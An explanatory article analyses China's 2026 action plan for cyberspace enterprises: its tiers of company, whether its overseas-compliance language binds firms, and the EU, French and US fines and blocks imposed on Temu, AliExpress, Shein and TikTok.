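# China's 2026 action plan for cyberspace enterprises and compliance with overseas laws

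## What is the plan, and which companies does it cover?

On 21 August 2026 China's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that sets the country's internet policy, published the Action Plan for Promoting the High-Quality Development of Cyberspace Enterprises (2026-2030) (促进网信企业高质量发展行动计划). The plan covers the companies behind China's digital economy, including AI labs, internet platforms, telecoms and computing providers, and cybersecurity firms. The Commission offers them help with research, finance, data and recruitment, and tightens the limits on how they compete and handle data. It also supports their expansion abroad and instructs them to comply with overseas laws, an instruction that drew much of the news coverage.

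The plan became public on 21 August. The state news agency Xinhua says only that it was issued "recently" (新华网, *《促进网信企业高质量发展行动计划（2026-2030年）》印发*, 2026). Party documents often circulate among officials before they appear in the press.

The plan aims to make Chinese cyberspace enterprises markedly stronger overall by 2030, with better technology, products and services, and to have a more complete set of rules that keeps the industry safe and orderly. The official summaries give no numerical targets for these goals, which is a choice, since other Chinese plans include them. In June 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and six other departments issued an action plan for platform companies alone. Yicai Global's *China Releases Action Plan to Promote Cooperation Among Firms in Platform Economy* (2026) reports that this plan provides for more than 100 pilot projects, at least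 10 service platforms and 60 applications of "intelligent services". Without a number, whether a whole industry has become "markedly" stronger is a matter of judgement.

### The Commission, the CAC and the five-year plan

Xi Jinping chairs the Commission, which began in 2014 as a "leading group" and took its present form in 2018. It brings together senior officials from across the Party and the government, so it can coordinate ministries that would not take orders from one another. The Commission's office handles its daily work and shares its staff with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. These staff draft the Commission's policy and follow up on it. Under the CAC name, they also write rules on data, algorithms and online content and punish companies that break them.

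This explains why accounts of the plan disagree about who issued it. Xinhua names the Commission. *CAC Released Action Plan for Promoting the High-Quality Development of Cyberspace*, from USITO, a trade body for American technology companies in China, names the CAC. The regulatory news service MLex similarly attributes the plan to "China's top internet regulator" in *China's five-year internet-tech plan targets AI chips, cutthroat competition* (2026). The difference has some practical importance because a regulator cannot promise bank finance or changes to how universities work with industry, whereas a Party commission that includes several ministries can at least press for them.

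中国网信网's *《促进网信企业高质量发展行动计划（2026-2030年）》答记者问* (2026), a set of questions and answers on the CAC's website, describes how the plan is to be carried out. Ministries are to consult one another through a national coordination mechanism for informatization, under the Commission's leadership. The CAC is to monitor cyberspace enterprises, hear their opinions regularly, evaluate the policy and spread practices that work. Its local branches are to find out what difficulties companies face. The CAC drafted the plan and will also do much of the evaluating, against goals without figures, so a finding of failure in 2030 is rather unlikely.

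An action plan (行动计划) is a standard Chinese policy document in which a Party or government body breaks a general aim into tasks for a fixed period and assigns them to departments and local offices. It ranks below a five-year plan and is not part of the legislative system, in which the National People's Congress passes laws, the State Council issues regulations and ministries write rules under them. Officials plan their work from it, and companies read it for signs of where approvals, funding and inspections will go.

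The action plan falls under China's fifteenth national five-year plan, which covers 2026-2030. In a Q&A, a CAC official called the action plan a concrete step in carrying out the Party leadership's decisions on cyberspace work in that period. The official also linked it to the "fourth plenum", the October 2025 meeting at which the Party's Central Committee adopted its proposals for the five-year plan. The larger aim is to make China a "cyber power" (网络强国), a phrase that appears in nearly all Chinese internet policy and refers to strength in digital technology generally, not only in security.

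In late October, the Commission followed the action plan with a wider National Informatization Plan for the same five years, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Unveils Five-Year Cyberspace Blueprint Setting 2030 Targets for 6G* (2026). The wider plan has ten main tasks and seven large projects, and covers the country's networks, public services and data flows, including sixth-generation mobile networks and a national blockchain network. One of the projects is about the overseas expansion of cyberspace enterprises, so the category from August is already part of a broader programme.

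### Support and discipline

The plan has seven actions and 21 measures. The CAC's site 中国网信网 gives the actions in this order:

| Action | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Cultivating companies | A system for picking out and supporting strong companies, with different treatment for three tiers |
| 2. Raising the capacity to innovate | Work on core technologies; a leading role for companies in research; commercial use of results |
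| 3. Upgrading other industries | Digital manufacturing, digital villages, digital consumption, lower-carbon operations |
| 4. Expanding in overseas markets | Companies' growth abroad |
| 5. Safe and orderly development | Security, "disorderly competition", internet legislation |
| 6. Improving the business environment | Fair competition; a better climate for companies online |
| 7. Securing resources | Finance, data, talent |

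Only the fifth action consists mainly of restraint, so by this count the plan contains more support than discipline. The count slightly overstates the difference, because the supportive parts also contain qualifying words such as "orderly", and the same regulator administers both the support and the discipline.

State television's news service gave reasons for the support in *分类分级支持网信企业发展 加快培育更多瞪羚企业* (央视新闻, 2026). It said Chinese companies have too little independent control of their core technology and do too little to upgrade other industries. Their expansion abroad lacks breadth and depth, and finance and other resources reach them unevenly. Even so, the core digital industries grew from 7.8% to more than 10.5% of GDP over the five years to 2025, according to the report.

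The plan covers core technology in the most detail. China Daily's *Plan to boost core tech and AI in cyberspace sector* (2026) says the Commission wants breakthroughs in high-end chips, basic and industrial software, network communications and data security. For AI companies, it lists high-end AI chips, better large language models and agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. MLex adds embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines. The plan stresses chips because American export controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022.

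To help companies, the plan lets capable ones lead national research projects, which state institutes once dominated, and the Commission encourages joint work with universities. Companies can expect priority and fast-track reviews for their intellectual property. The Commission also wants them to take part in open-source projects, which matters to Chinese AI labs because many of them publish open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run).

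In July 2022, near the end of a long campaign against large platforms, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaches of data law. The new plan is milder in tone, but according to MLex it tightens oversight of data risks, algorithms and cutthroat competition.

Chinese officials use "disorderly competition" largely to mean price wars in which platforms spend heavily on subsidies, or make their merchants pay for discounts, until few participants earn anything. Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan fought such a war over food delivery in 2025. An amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, already bars platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost, so the plan adds pressure to an existing policy.

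央视新闻 reports that the Commission also wants faster work on laws for AI, online abuse, the digital economy, internet platforms and blockchain, and detailed rules to complete two existing regulations, on the protection of minors online and on network data security. China has so far governed AI mainly through ministerial rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative services. A company that signs up for the plan's support in 2026 may face quite different domestic laws before the plan ends.

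The sixth action, on the business environment, belongs partly to each side. It commits the CAC to continue its "Clear and Bright" campaigns, in which officials order platforms to remove unwanted content, against people who spread rumours about companies and entrepreneurs, publish fake product tests or disparage the quality of goods. Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright* (2026) translates the order for one such campaign in 2026, in which the central office tells the Party cyberspace offices of every province to carry out two months of nationwide enforcement. Companies under attack from extortionists will welcome the campaigns. But malicious hype is hard to distinguish from a harsh, accurate review, and state television's account of the plan mentions no safeguard for accurate criticism.

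### What "cyberspace enterprise" means

The plan defines a cyberspace enterprise (网信企业) as a company whose core driving force is network information technology and whose main business is cybersecurity and informatization, according to the announcement on the CAC's WeChat account, 网信中国's *中央网络安全和信息化委员会印发《促进网信企业高质量发展行动计划（2026-2030年）》* (2026).

The term 网信 is short for "cybersecurity and informatization", and the same two characters appear in the short names of the Commission and the CAC. A 网信企业 is in effect a company in the field that these bodies oversee. The category is broad mainly because "informatization" (信息化) is the Chinese policy word for the spread of digital technology through the economy, government and daily life, so almost any online business can qualify. USITO translates 网信企业 as "cyberspace and informatization enterprise", which is clumsier than "cyberspace enterprise" but closer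 to the Chinese.

The requirement about main business narrows the category. A bank with thousands of programmers does not qualify, because its main business is lending. A carmaker does not qualify either, at least as long as it earns its money from cars.

State television's 央视新闻 gives examples of the companies covered: internet platforms, basic telecommunications and computing power companies, AI companies and cybersecurity companies. Its list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on". Neither this list nor the official definition mentions e-commerce, but online marketplaces are covered as internet platforms, which is how Chinese regulators usually class them. For example, the State Administration for Market Regulation's 2021 draft guidelines list online sales first among six types of internet platform. China Daily also reports that the plan encourages companies to expand cooperation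 abroad in e-commerce, as well as in digital infrastructure, AI and mobile payments, which suggests that the plan includes e-commerce companies.

The term "cyberspace enterprise" has no legal force of its own. Chinese statutes attach duties to other categories, such as the "network operator" in the Cybersecurity Law or the "personal information handler" in the Personal Information Protection Law. A company takes on those duties through its activities, whether or not it is called a cyberspace enterprise. The label matters for policy because it identifies which companies may receive the plan's support and which ones the CAC will monitor.

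The category "cyberspace enterprise" comes from Xi Jinping's speeches. The CAC's official quoted Xi, without saying when he spoke, as having said that a digital economy needs a number of competitive cyberspace enterprises, and that the country must firmly support them in growing bigger and stronger while guiding their development. At a symposium on cybersecurity and informatization in Beijing in April 2016, Xi set out three principles for internet companies: support alongside regulation, policy guidance alongside management by law, and economic benefit alongside social benefit. The plan's working principles repeat them almost word for word. The term "cyberspace enterprise" was in use in policy by 2018, when the CAC and the securities regulator issued a joint opinion on how capital markets could serve such companies.

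The plan therefore builds on the principles Xi addressed to internet companies in 2016, when that mostly meant search engines, social media and online shops. The Commission now applies them to a much larger group that includes AI model makers and data centre owners.

### Three tiers of company

The Commission does not intend to treat all these companies alike. It sorts them into three tiers, and 央视新闻 describes what each can expect.

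Ecosystem-leading companies (生态主导型) are those that many other businesses depend on, as sellers depend on a marketplace or developers on a cloud service. The plan aims for them to become "strong" and calls on them to use their technology, staff, money, sales channels and data to take part in global technical cooperation and build an ecosystem that can compete internationally.

Industry-leading companies (产业引领型) dominate a narrower field. They are meant to become "excellent" by combining the links of their supply and innovation chains and building an advantage in their specialism that rivals cannot easily copy.

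High-growth innovative companies (高成长创新型) are the young ones, which the plan aims to make "large". This is the tier for which state television explicitly mentions finance. The Commission hopes for more "gazelles", small companies that grow very fast, and more "unicorns", private companies worth over a billion dollars.

"Strong, excellent and large" is a familiar formula from policy on state-owned enterprises. The plan applies "strong" to the giants and "large" only to the newcomers. After the campaign against platforms in the early 2020s, it would make sense for the Commission to want its biggest companies to improve their technology and expand abroad without taking a larger share of the domestic market. But a company builds an ecosystem by making itself hard to avoid, which also gets it into trouble with competition authorities in China and elsewhere.

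The official summaries name no companies and give no revenue, user or staff thresholds for the tiers. According to 央视新闻, the plan provides for creating standards to sort companies. Until those standards exist, anyone assigning a particular company to a tier is guessing.

### Five companies against the definition

ByteDance is the easiest company to place. It owns the video apps Douyin and TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and sells cloud computing, so it fits three of state television's four descriptions. It should be in the ecosystem-leading tier if any company is.

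Qihoo 360 fits the definition most literally because it is known for cybersecurity, and it probably belongs among the industry leaders. In 2020 the United States cited national security and foreign policy when it added the company to its Entity List, which restricts American firms from supplying it with technology. Qihoo 360 could still be on that list even if it complied perfectly with the laws of its host countries (the foreign countries where it operates or has users).

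DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab known for its open-weight models, is clearly an AI company, but its tier is hard to guess. Its youth and fast growth suggest the high-growth group, though developers around the world build on its models, which looks like an ecosystem. Unlike an app or a shop, it can also export the technology itself. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had completed a registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. People outside China could already use DeepSeek's service without this registration.

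PDD Holdings owns the shopping platform Pinduoduo in China and Temu abroad. It earns its money chiefly from the merchants on its platforms, who pay it for advertising and for handling transactions. That makes it an internet platform company in the ordinary sense rather than a retailer, and so a cyberspace enterprise. However, its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and it gives a Dublin address as its head office. The definition leaves open whether a Chinese cyberspace enterprise must be incorporated or headquartered in China.

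Shein is harder to classify. The fashion company has its headquarters in Singapore, which makes it formally foreign, but it started in Nanjing and is still closely tied to China through much of its staff and thousands of suppliers in the south of the country. It also sought the Chinese securities regulator's consent when it planned to list its shares in London. Its type of business is unclear too, because it runs a marketplace for other sellers but also designs and sells clothes under its own brand. A strict reader could say that its main business is clothing. Shein may be best seen as a borderline case. Chinese officials can treat it as a Chinese company when its data or suppliers are at stake, and it can call itself Singaporean when that helps.

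Covering such different businesses in one plan has advantages. Many large Chinese companies operate in shopping, cloud computing and AI, and separate programmes would each cover only part of their business. Nearly all the companies need engineers, data, capital and legal advice about foreign markets, and one coordinating body can raise those needs with several ministries at once. Young AI labs also benefit from being grouped with older platforms, which have spent years learning how foreign regulators work.

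The plan's broad coverage makes it less precise, especially about compliance abroad. Temu has to deal with unsafe toys, customs duties and misleading discounts, while DeepSeek faces questions about where its users' data goes, what its models were trained on and who downloads them. In Yicai Global's *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global* (2026), published a week after the plan, the lawyer Gu Zhaoqin of Duan & Duan Law Firm says AI companies face widening national-security scrutiny, rules on moving data across borders and regulations that differ from country to country. Gu advises building compliance into products from the outset. For an AI lab, that means choosing training data and server locations before releasing a model; for a marketplace, it means checking sellers and parcels every day. Guidance written for both will be too general for either unless the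 CAC and the ministries break it down by type of business.

A Party commission's description of companies like Qihoo 360 as an important force in building a cyber power also carries a political risk, which is greater for some companies than for others. Qihoo 360 has little to lose from the description, but foreign politicians who want to treat every Chinese platform as an arm of the state may cite it against PDD and Shein, which have placed their head offices outside China.

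## What does the plan say about overseas laws, and is it binding?

According to the official summaries, the plan will give companies more guidance on compliance abroad. The summaries contain no order to obey foreign law and no penalty for breaking it, but much of the news coverage reported that Beijing had told its companies to comply with overseas laws. Xinhua published the full Chinese text on 21 August under the plan's own title, but the wording below comes from the official summaries, which do not include the verb the Commission used when referring to foreign law.

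### The overseas action, clause by clause

Two of the plan's 21 measures concern expansion abroad. 网信中国's announcement describes them in a single line, as support for companies' orderly "going out" (走出去, the Chinese policy term for investing and selling abroad) and a service system for companies that do so. The CAC's questions and answers repeat the line word for word, and neither text mentions foreign law.

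State television's 央视新闻 gives the fullest official wording. In it, the Commission first says it wants to "support and encourage" (支持和鼓励) cyberspace enterprises to compete internationally, which is voluntary for companies.

The Commission then singles out strong companies in computing power, cloud services and AI, supporting their expansion overseas "in an orderly way" and "on the premise of guarding against risks" (在防范风险的前提下). "Orderly" is common in Chinese economic policy and usually means that officials want some say over who expands, where and how fast. The report does not specify the risks, which could include fines from foreign regulators and the loss of Chinese technology or data to another country. A company that opens its systems to a foreign regulator may avoid a fine but hand over data that Beijing wants to keep in China.

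The clause after the one on the service system comes closest to addressing foreign law. It reads "strengthen compliance guidance for cyberspace enterprises' overseas operations" (加强网信企业海外经营合规指引). The Chinese sentence has no stated subject, which is normal in policy documents, where the implied subject is usually the government. On this reading, officials have to produce better guidance, and what companies must do depends on what that guidance contains.

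"Compliance" (合规) covers more than obeying foreign law. Chinese guidelines from 2018 define it as conduct that follows laws and regulations, international treaties, regulatory requirements, industry standards, business custom, ethics and a company's own rules. The promised guidance could therefore explain the GDPR (the European Union's main privacy law), China's own rules on sending data abroad, or both.

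None of the summaries identifies which body is responsible for this guidance. The CAC leads the follow-up and is the obvious candidate to advise on data and online content. But most earlier guidance for companies abroad came from the Ministry of Commerce and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, and both know more about foreign investment.

### Ordered, guided or encouraged

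Chinese officials choose the verbs in policy documents with some care. The verbs form a rough scale:

| Chinese | Usual translation | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| 应当, 必须, 不得 | shall, must, must not | A legal duty, if the sentence stands in a law or regulation |
| 要求, 督促 | require, urge | Officials press the company and may check on it |
| 引导, 指导 | guide, sometimes "direct" | Officials advise, and a company that ignores them may lose goodwill |
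| 支持, 鼓励 | support, encourage | An offer that the company can decline |

The summaries of the overseas action apply only verbs from the bottom row of the table to companies. The noun "guidance" (指引) belongs in the row above.

The headline claim that Beijing "directs" firms to obey foreign laws is therefore stronger than the official summaries support. The summaries show that Beijing offers its firms guidance on complying abroad, but not that it requires them to comply. The wording may come from translation. Chinese plans often tell officials to "guide" companies to respect the host country's law, and 指导 can be translated as "direct," but English readers will take that as an order to the company.

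A tougher verb in the full text would change the tone but would not create a legal duty, which depends on the type of document. For example, on 3 December 2026 the Ministry of Commerce published the fourth edition of its safety guide for Chinese companies and staff abroad, revised by a contractors' trade association. Yicai's *商务部更新版出海“必读书”来了！* (2026) reports that the guide "requires" (要求) companies to treat local compliance as a strict minimum. It also warns them that collecting or transferring the data of staff and visitors without permission can lead to fines under local privacy law. Yet the ministry's spokesperson, He Yandong, described the guide as a reference book. The guide also advises companies to report to the ministry any improper secondary sanctions, which are penalties for dealing with a sanctioned party. Its firm language about local law still leaves room for China's blocking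 rules, which forbid companies to comply with certain foreign measures.

### A response to fines and blocks?

Xinhua says the plan is meant to strengthen policy guidance, improve access to resources, make companies livelier and promote orderly development. State television complained that there is too little expansion abroad. Some reports present the plan as Beijing's answer to the fines and blocks that Chinese platforms have met abroad, but the official explanations mention neither.

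The choice of companies also doesn't fit well with the idea that the plan is a response to fines. Shopping and video platforms such as Temu and TikTok have had much of the trouble with foreign regulators, while 央视新闻 lists computing power, cloud services and AI as the fields to support. But the same report includes internet platforms among cyberspace enterprises, so the general support for competing abroad covers them too.

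Still, officials were clearly considering foreign regulation before August. In October 2025 the government issued its first comprehensive plan of support services for companies with foreign operations. MLex's *China unveils plan to support its outbound firms amid rising compliance risks* (2025) links that plan to growing regulatory and geopolitical risk.

At a Beijing forum on 9 July 2026, six weeks before the action plan appeared, Baidu's executive vice president Luo Rong said AI companies had to expand abroad because AI is a global business, but rules in China and elsewhere were changing fast, and moving data across borders and back to China had become too complex for any single company. Luo concluded that companies urgently needed policy guidance and support from the state (每日经济新闻, 2026, *国际局势与监管环境日益复杂，中国企业如何有序“走出去”*). Cai Kaiming, a senior partner at the law firm Dacheng, told the same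 forum that companies save money by checking compliance at the start of a project, and urged them to comment on draft laws in China and abroad during consultations.

The plan's compliance guidance looks a lot like what Luo requested, so it is at least partly a service to companies that want to expand. Fines probably helped create the demand for it, but no official summary links the guidance to fines.

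### Whom the plan binds

A plan from a Party commission binds Party bodies and, through them, the government. Ministries and local cyberspace offices must carry out the parts assigned to them, and officials who neglect this work risk a poor appraisal or Party discipline.

Companies are in a different position because an action plan is not legislation. The Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and rules to create penalties, and the Administrative Licensing Law stops lesser documents from creating new licences. The CAC therefore could not use the action plan to fine a platform for breaching the GDPR. It could impose a fine only if the same conduct also broke a Chinese law, regulation or rule.

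The official summaries mention no penalty tied to the overseas action. The harshest wording in 央视新闻's report is about the Chinese internet, where the Commission wants better-adapted supervision and a hard crackdown on illegal conduct. That wording appears next to the planned domestic laws, separate from the passage on expansion abroad.

State-owned companies have less freedom to treat the plan as advice. State television describes the large telecoms operators as cyberspace enterprises, and the Party and the state choose their leaders. For those executives, a Party plan works much like an instruction from the owner. Private companies also have Party organisations, which the Company Law requires them to accommodate, and managers who are Party members have a duty to carry out Party decisions. It is hard to tell from outside how far this affects a decision about, say, content moderation in Germany.

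Since 1 July 2026, companies investing abroad have also had a fully binding text to follow: the State Council's regulation on outbound investment, the first administrative regulation in this field. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Ministry of Commerce's research academy, told CCTV News that officials used to manage companies mainly before they invested, and that some companies did not fully meet their obligations afterwards. The regulation extends supervision to the whole life of an investment.

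Zhou gave three reasons for the change. Officials need to know how Chinese investments are developing before they can make policy or talk to host governments. Investments may also last for decades, and in that time a company may have disputes with its host country that it cannot settle alone. Finally, many companies are entering new industries that still lack adequate rules. Chinese investors have set up more than 50,000 companies in over 190 countries and regions.

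### Influence without penalties

Companies will take notice of the plan even where regulators can only advise, because they have good reason to stay on good terms with the bodies that carry it out. The CAC assesses transfers of important data and large volumes of personal data out of China, conducts a cybersecurity review when a platform with more than a million users wants to list its shares abroad, and registers public generative AI services.

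Didi's case shows the risk of ignoring such advice. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2021 that the CAC had suggested the company postpone its share listing in New York. The suggestion had no legal force, and Didi went ahead on 30 June. But the CAC had extensive legal powers, and two days later it opened a cybersecurity review. It soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In 2022 it fined Didi, at least formally for breaking China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws.

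Financing is a gentler way to influence companies. The Commission wants promising cyberspace enterprises to receive it, and state-owned banks and policy insurers tend to follow such signals. Once officials have standards for sorting companies into the plan's tiers, they could count a clean record abroad in a company's favour, though the summaries do not mention such a criterion.

Zhou said that officials would update the catalogues they have written with some host countries, which list the industries where those countries want foreign investment. China also lists fields in which it restricts or forbids investment abroad, for example where a project could draw a company into a dispute over water or a geopolitical conflict. A company that follows these lists can expect easier approval for investing abroad.

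The plan's influence is limited to the Chinese side. A company with users in France has to obey French and EU law with or without the plan. Inside the company, the plan may help a compliance manager argue for staff and money, since the manager can now cite Party policy. It may also weaken the case of a company that asks Beijing for diplomatic help after plainly breaking a consumer law abroad.

### Earlier instructions to respect local law

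Chinese authorities were telling companies to respect host-country law long before 2026, sometimes in stronger terms. Under a 2008 State Council regulation, construction contractors working abroad "shall" (应当) comply with the law of the country where the project is. In 2014 the Ministry of Commerce adopted rules under which companies "shall require" (应当要求) the foreign businesses they invest in to comply with local law. Unlike the action plan, both are legal instruments.

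In December 2017, the NDRC and four other bodies issued a code of conduct for private companies investing abroad, after several Chinese groups had bought foreign hotels, insurers and football clubs on a scale that alarmed Beijing. The matching phrase is the heading of the code's second part, "operate lawfully, compliantly and in good faith" (依法合规诚信经营). That part covers duties under both Chinese and local law.

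The 2018 guidelines on compliance in overseas operations are much more practical. Seven bodies, again including the NDRC, issued them that December, eight months after the United States barred the telecoms equipment maker ZTE from buying American parts, which nearly put it out of business. The guidelines tell companies to ensure "full-process, all-round compliance" (全流程、全方位合规) and describe how to set up a compliance department, assess risks and train staff. For day-to-day operations abroad, they already listed data and privacy protection alongside labour rights, bribery and competition law.

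China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented the Global Data Security Initiative, a set of proposed commitments for governments, in September 2020, when the Trump administration was trying to keep Chinese apps and equipment out of American networks. In the Chinese text, states should "require companies to strictly abide by the law of the host country" (要求企业严格遵守所在国法律). The official English version has "encourage" instead of "require", so readers of the two versions could reach opposite conclusions about how firmly Beijing means such instructions.

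The CAC has also issued guidance to digital companies abroad before. In July 2021, under its Party name, it joined the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in issuing guidelines on overseas investment in the digital economy. China Justice Observer's *Guidelines for Outbound Investment and Cooperation on Digital Economy* (2021) classes them as government policy, still valid and applicable nationwide.

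The June 2026 platform-economy plan is the closest in time to the action plan. USITO's *MIIT and Six Other Departments Release the Action Plan* lists international expansion among the platform plan's priorities. Xinhua's *China unveils action plan on coordinated development of platform enterprises* (2026) describes the plan's aim of "openness synergy" between large and small companies and its work on algorithm transparency. Neither account mentions foreign law.

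Compared with these documents, the August plan has a higher-ranking issuer and puts AI and computing companies at the front of the expansion abroad. The CAC is to monitor cyberspace enterprises, so it will also be following any company that runs into trouble with a foreign regulator. It can help that company and, on other matters, punish it.

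## What fines and blocks have Chinese platforms met abroad?

Foreign authorities have fined Chinese platforms for conduct such as leaving dangerous toys on sale or advertising false discounts. India and the United States have also acted against Chinese apps because of who owns them. The compliance guidance promised in the action plan could help companies avoid fines, but it can't resolve objections to Chinese ownership.

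| Company | Authority and law | Reason | Measure | Company's answer and latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | European Commission, Digital Services Act | Poor assessment of the risk of illegal goods | €200m, May 2026 | Under appeal |
| AliExpress | European Commission, Digital Services Act | Poor assessment and control of the same risk | €550m, July 2026 | Announced an appeal |
| Shein | French consumer agency, consumer law | Misleading discounts | €40m, July 2025 | Accepted |
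| Shein | French privacy regulator, Data Protection Act | Cookies without consent | €150m, September 2025 | Announced an appeal |
| Shein | French consumer agency, consumer and environmental law | Order confirmations, returns, product information | €22.5m, June 2026 | Contests both fines |
| Shein | US Federal Trade Commission, consumer law | Delivery times, reviews, claims about suppliers | $100m, November 2026 | Settled without admitting liability |
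| TikTok | Irish privacy regulator, GDPR | Children's accounts public by default | €345m, September 2023 | Challenged in court |
| TikTok and others | Indian IT ministry, Information Technology Act | National security | Blocked since June 2020 | TikTok denied sharing data with China |
| TikTok | US Congress, 2024 divestiture law | Chinese ownership | Sale or ban | Lost in court; new owners since January 2026 |

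### How Brussels tested Temu

The EU fined Temu under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on how online platforms must handle illegal content, unsafe goods and systemic risks. The strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal products, and act to reduce those risks.

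Temu broke the DSA by failing to find out how often its shoppers would come across unsafe goods, such as toys that can choke a baby, and which features of its site made that more likely. News reports often describe the fine as a punishment for selling unsafe goods, which is slightly inaccurate because a seller who ships such goods breaks product safety law.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. It sent Temu formal questions in June and October 2024 and opened proceedings on 31 October. An independent testing organisation then ordered products for the Commission as an ordinary customer would and examined them. Officials also used data from customs and market surveillance authorities, and compared all of this evidence with Temu's own risk assessments for 2024 and 2025.

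The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three failings. Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of examining its own service. It had seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to encounter illegal goods. A very high percentage of the chargers checked failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys contained too much of some chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Temu had also not properly considered whether its recommendations, or the influencers it pays to promote products, helped illegal goods spread.

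The announcement gives no percentages and describes the chargers as "selected", so we can't use the test to estimate how much of Temu's whole catalogue is illegal. I don't think the case required that figure, because Temu could have run the same kind of test itself, and its assessment lacked such evidence.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys* puts Temu's fine at about 0.4% of group revenue. The maximum fine for its parent, PDD Holdings, would have been roughly €3 billion. The European Commission says it considered the nature of the breach, how long it lasted and how many users it affected in setting the fine.

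Temu called its €200 million EU fine disproportionate (Politis, *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*). In August, Tar and Crofts (2026) reported in *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine* that PDD and its subsidiary Whaleco had appealed. An appeal to the EU courts does not by itself suspend the decision, so Temu still had to submit a plan to fix the problems.

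The European Commission accepted that plan on 26 October. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu will analyse the risks of its platform, measure whether its countermeasures work, and look for weaknesses in its content moderation and recommendations. It will also examine how sellers use its features to push illegal listings. A company can do all of this without changing its owners or leaving China. An interim assessment is due within four months, and further failures could bring recurring penalties.

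### AliExpress and Shein

Less than two months after fining Temu, the European Commission imposed a larger fine, €550 million, on AliExpress, Alibaba's marketplace for foreign shoppers. It found that AliExpress had overstated how well it detected and removed illegal products and had not properly checked whether it had enough resources to monitor them. Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026) reports that investigators found counterfeits and unsafe toys still on the site after they had been flagged. Temu's fine covered only its assessment of risks, but AliExpress also failed to take effective measures against them, according to the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). This probably explains part of the difference between the fines. Alibaba is also much bigger than Temu's parent, PDD, and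 its fine was a similar share of annual revenue, a little over 0.4% of about a trillion yuan.

AliExpress has a better argument than Temu that its fine was harsh, because in June 2025 it made binding commitments on advertising, recommendations and the tracing of sellers that the European Commission accepted. In *速賣通遭重罰* (2026), Deng Zhisong, a senior partner at the Beijing law firm Dacheng, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that it was debatable whether so large a fine was proportionate after such commitments, and that an appeal could set an important precedent. But the fine concerns conduct up to at least June 2025, according to ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026), so most of the promised improvements came after that period. Jahangir adds that the Commission found the commitments short on measurable targets and outside verification.

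The company told reporters on the day of the fine that it planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). It had until 20 October to submit its own plan. Under the DSA's timetable, the decision on that plan is due around 20 December.

Shein's cases in France are individually smaller but more varied. In July 2025 the consumer protection agency, the DGCCRF, fined it €40 million for misleading discounts, after finding that more than half of the advertised price cuts it checked were not price cuts. Shein accepted the fine. China Economic Review's *Fast fashion gets fined* (2026) reports that it also covered greenwashing, meaning unsupported environmental claims. A separate fine of €1.098 million, for leaving out environmental information about products, was the agency's first of that kind, according to Vuchot, Harelimana and Saab's *1.098 million fine for non-compliance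 with information on the environmental qualities*.

France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, imposed the largest French penalty in September 2025, when it fined Shein's Irish subsidiary €150 million. The CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025) traces the case to an inspection of shein.com in August 2023. The site placed cookies on visitors' devices before they had agreed, gave them incomplete information and did not give them an effective way to refuse. Ireland would normally have led a case under the GDPR because Shein has its European base there, but France could act alone under its own law on cookies. Shein called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

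In June 2026 the DGCCRF imposed two more fines on Shein, €16.7 million over order confirmations and €5.8 million over returns and environmental information, according to a report carried by Euronext. These brought the French total to more than €210 million. Shein is contesting both. In Retail Systems' *Shein fined €22m over alleged returns and product information failures* (2026), a spokesperson says the agency knew of the problem for over a year without raising it, then multiplied an arbitrary amount by the number of emails sent in that time. If that's accurate, Shein has a point about fair warning, though it doesn't dispute that there was a technical fault.

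France also tried to suspend Shein's marketplace after officials found childlike sex dolls for sale on it, but the Paris Court of Appeal refused in March 2026. In July, in a case brought by Lacoste, a Paris court provisionally barred Shein from selling goods that imitate the brand's crocodile. The order applies across the EU, according to Boursorama's *La justice française interdit à Shein de vendre dans l'UE des produits* (2026).

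The sex dolls also contributed to a DSA investigation that the European Commission opened into Shein in February 2026. It covers illegal products, addictive design and recommendations. *Shein afronta multas potenciales de hasta 3.800 millones solo por sus litigios* (García Ropero, 2026) put Shein's possible fines in Europe at up to €3.8 billion, with this investigation as the biggest threat. That total assumes the legal maximum, which no Chinese platform has come near under the DSA so far.

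In the United States, Shein agreed on 24 November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. The FTC alleged that Shein had misled customers about delivery times and reviews, and had described some Chinese cotton as American (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The settlement bars Shein from suppressing bad reviews and from making deceptive claims about supplier audits. A court must first approve the deal, according to Yicai Global's *Shein Reaches USD100 Million Settlement With US’ FTC* (2026). Shein still disagrees with parts of the FTC's account, and told investors that the payment would probably not materially affect its business.

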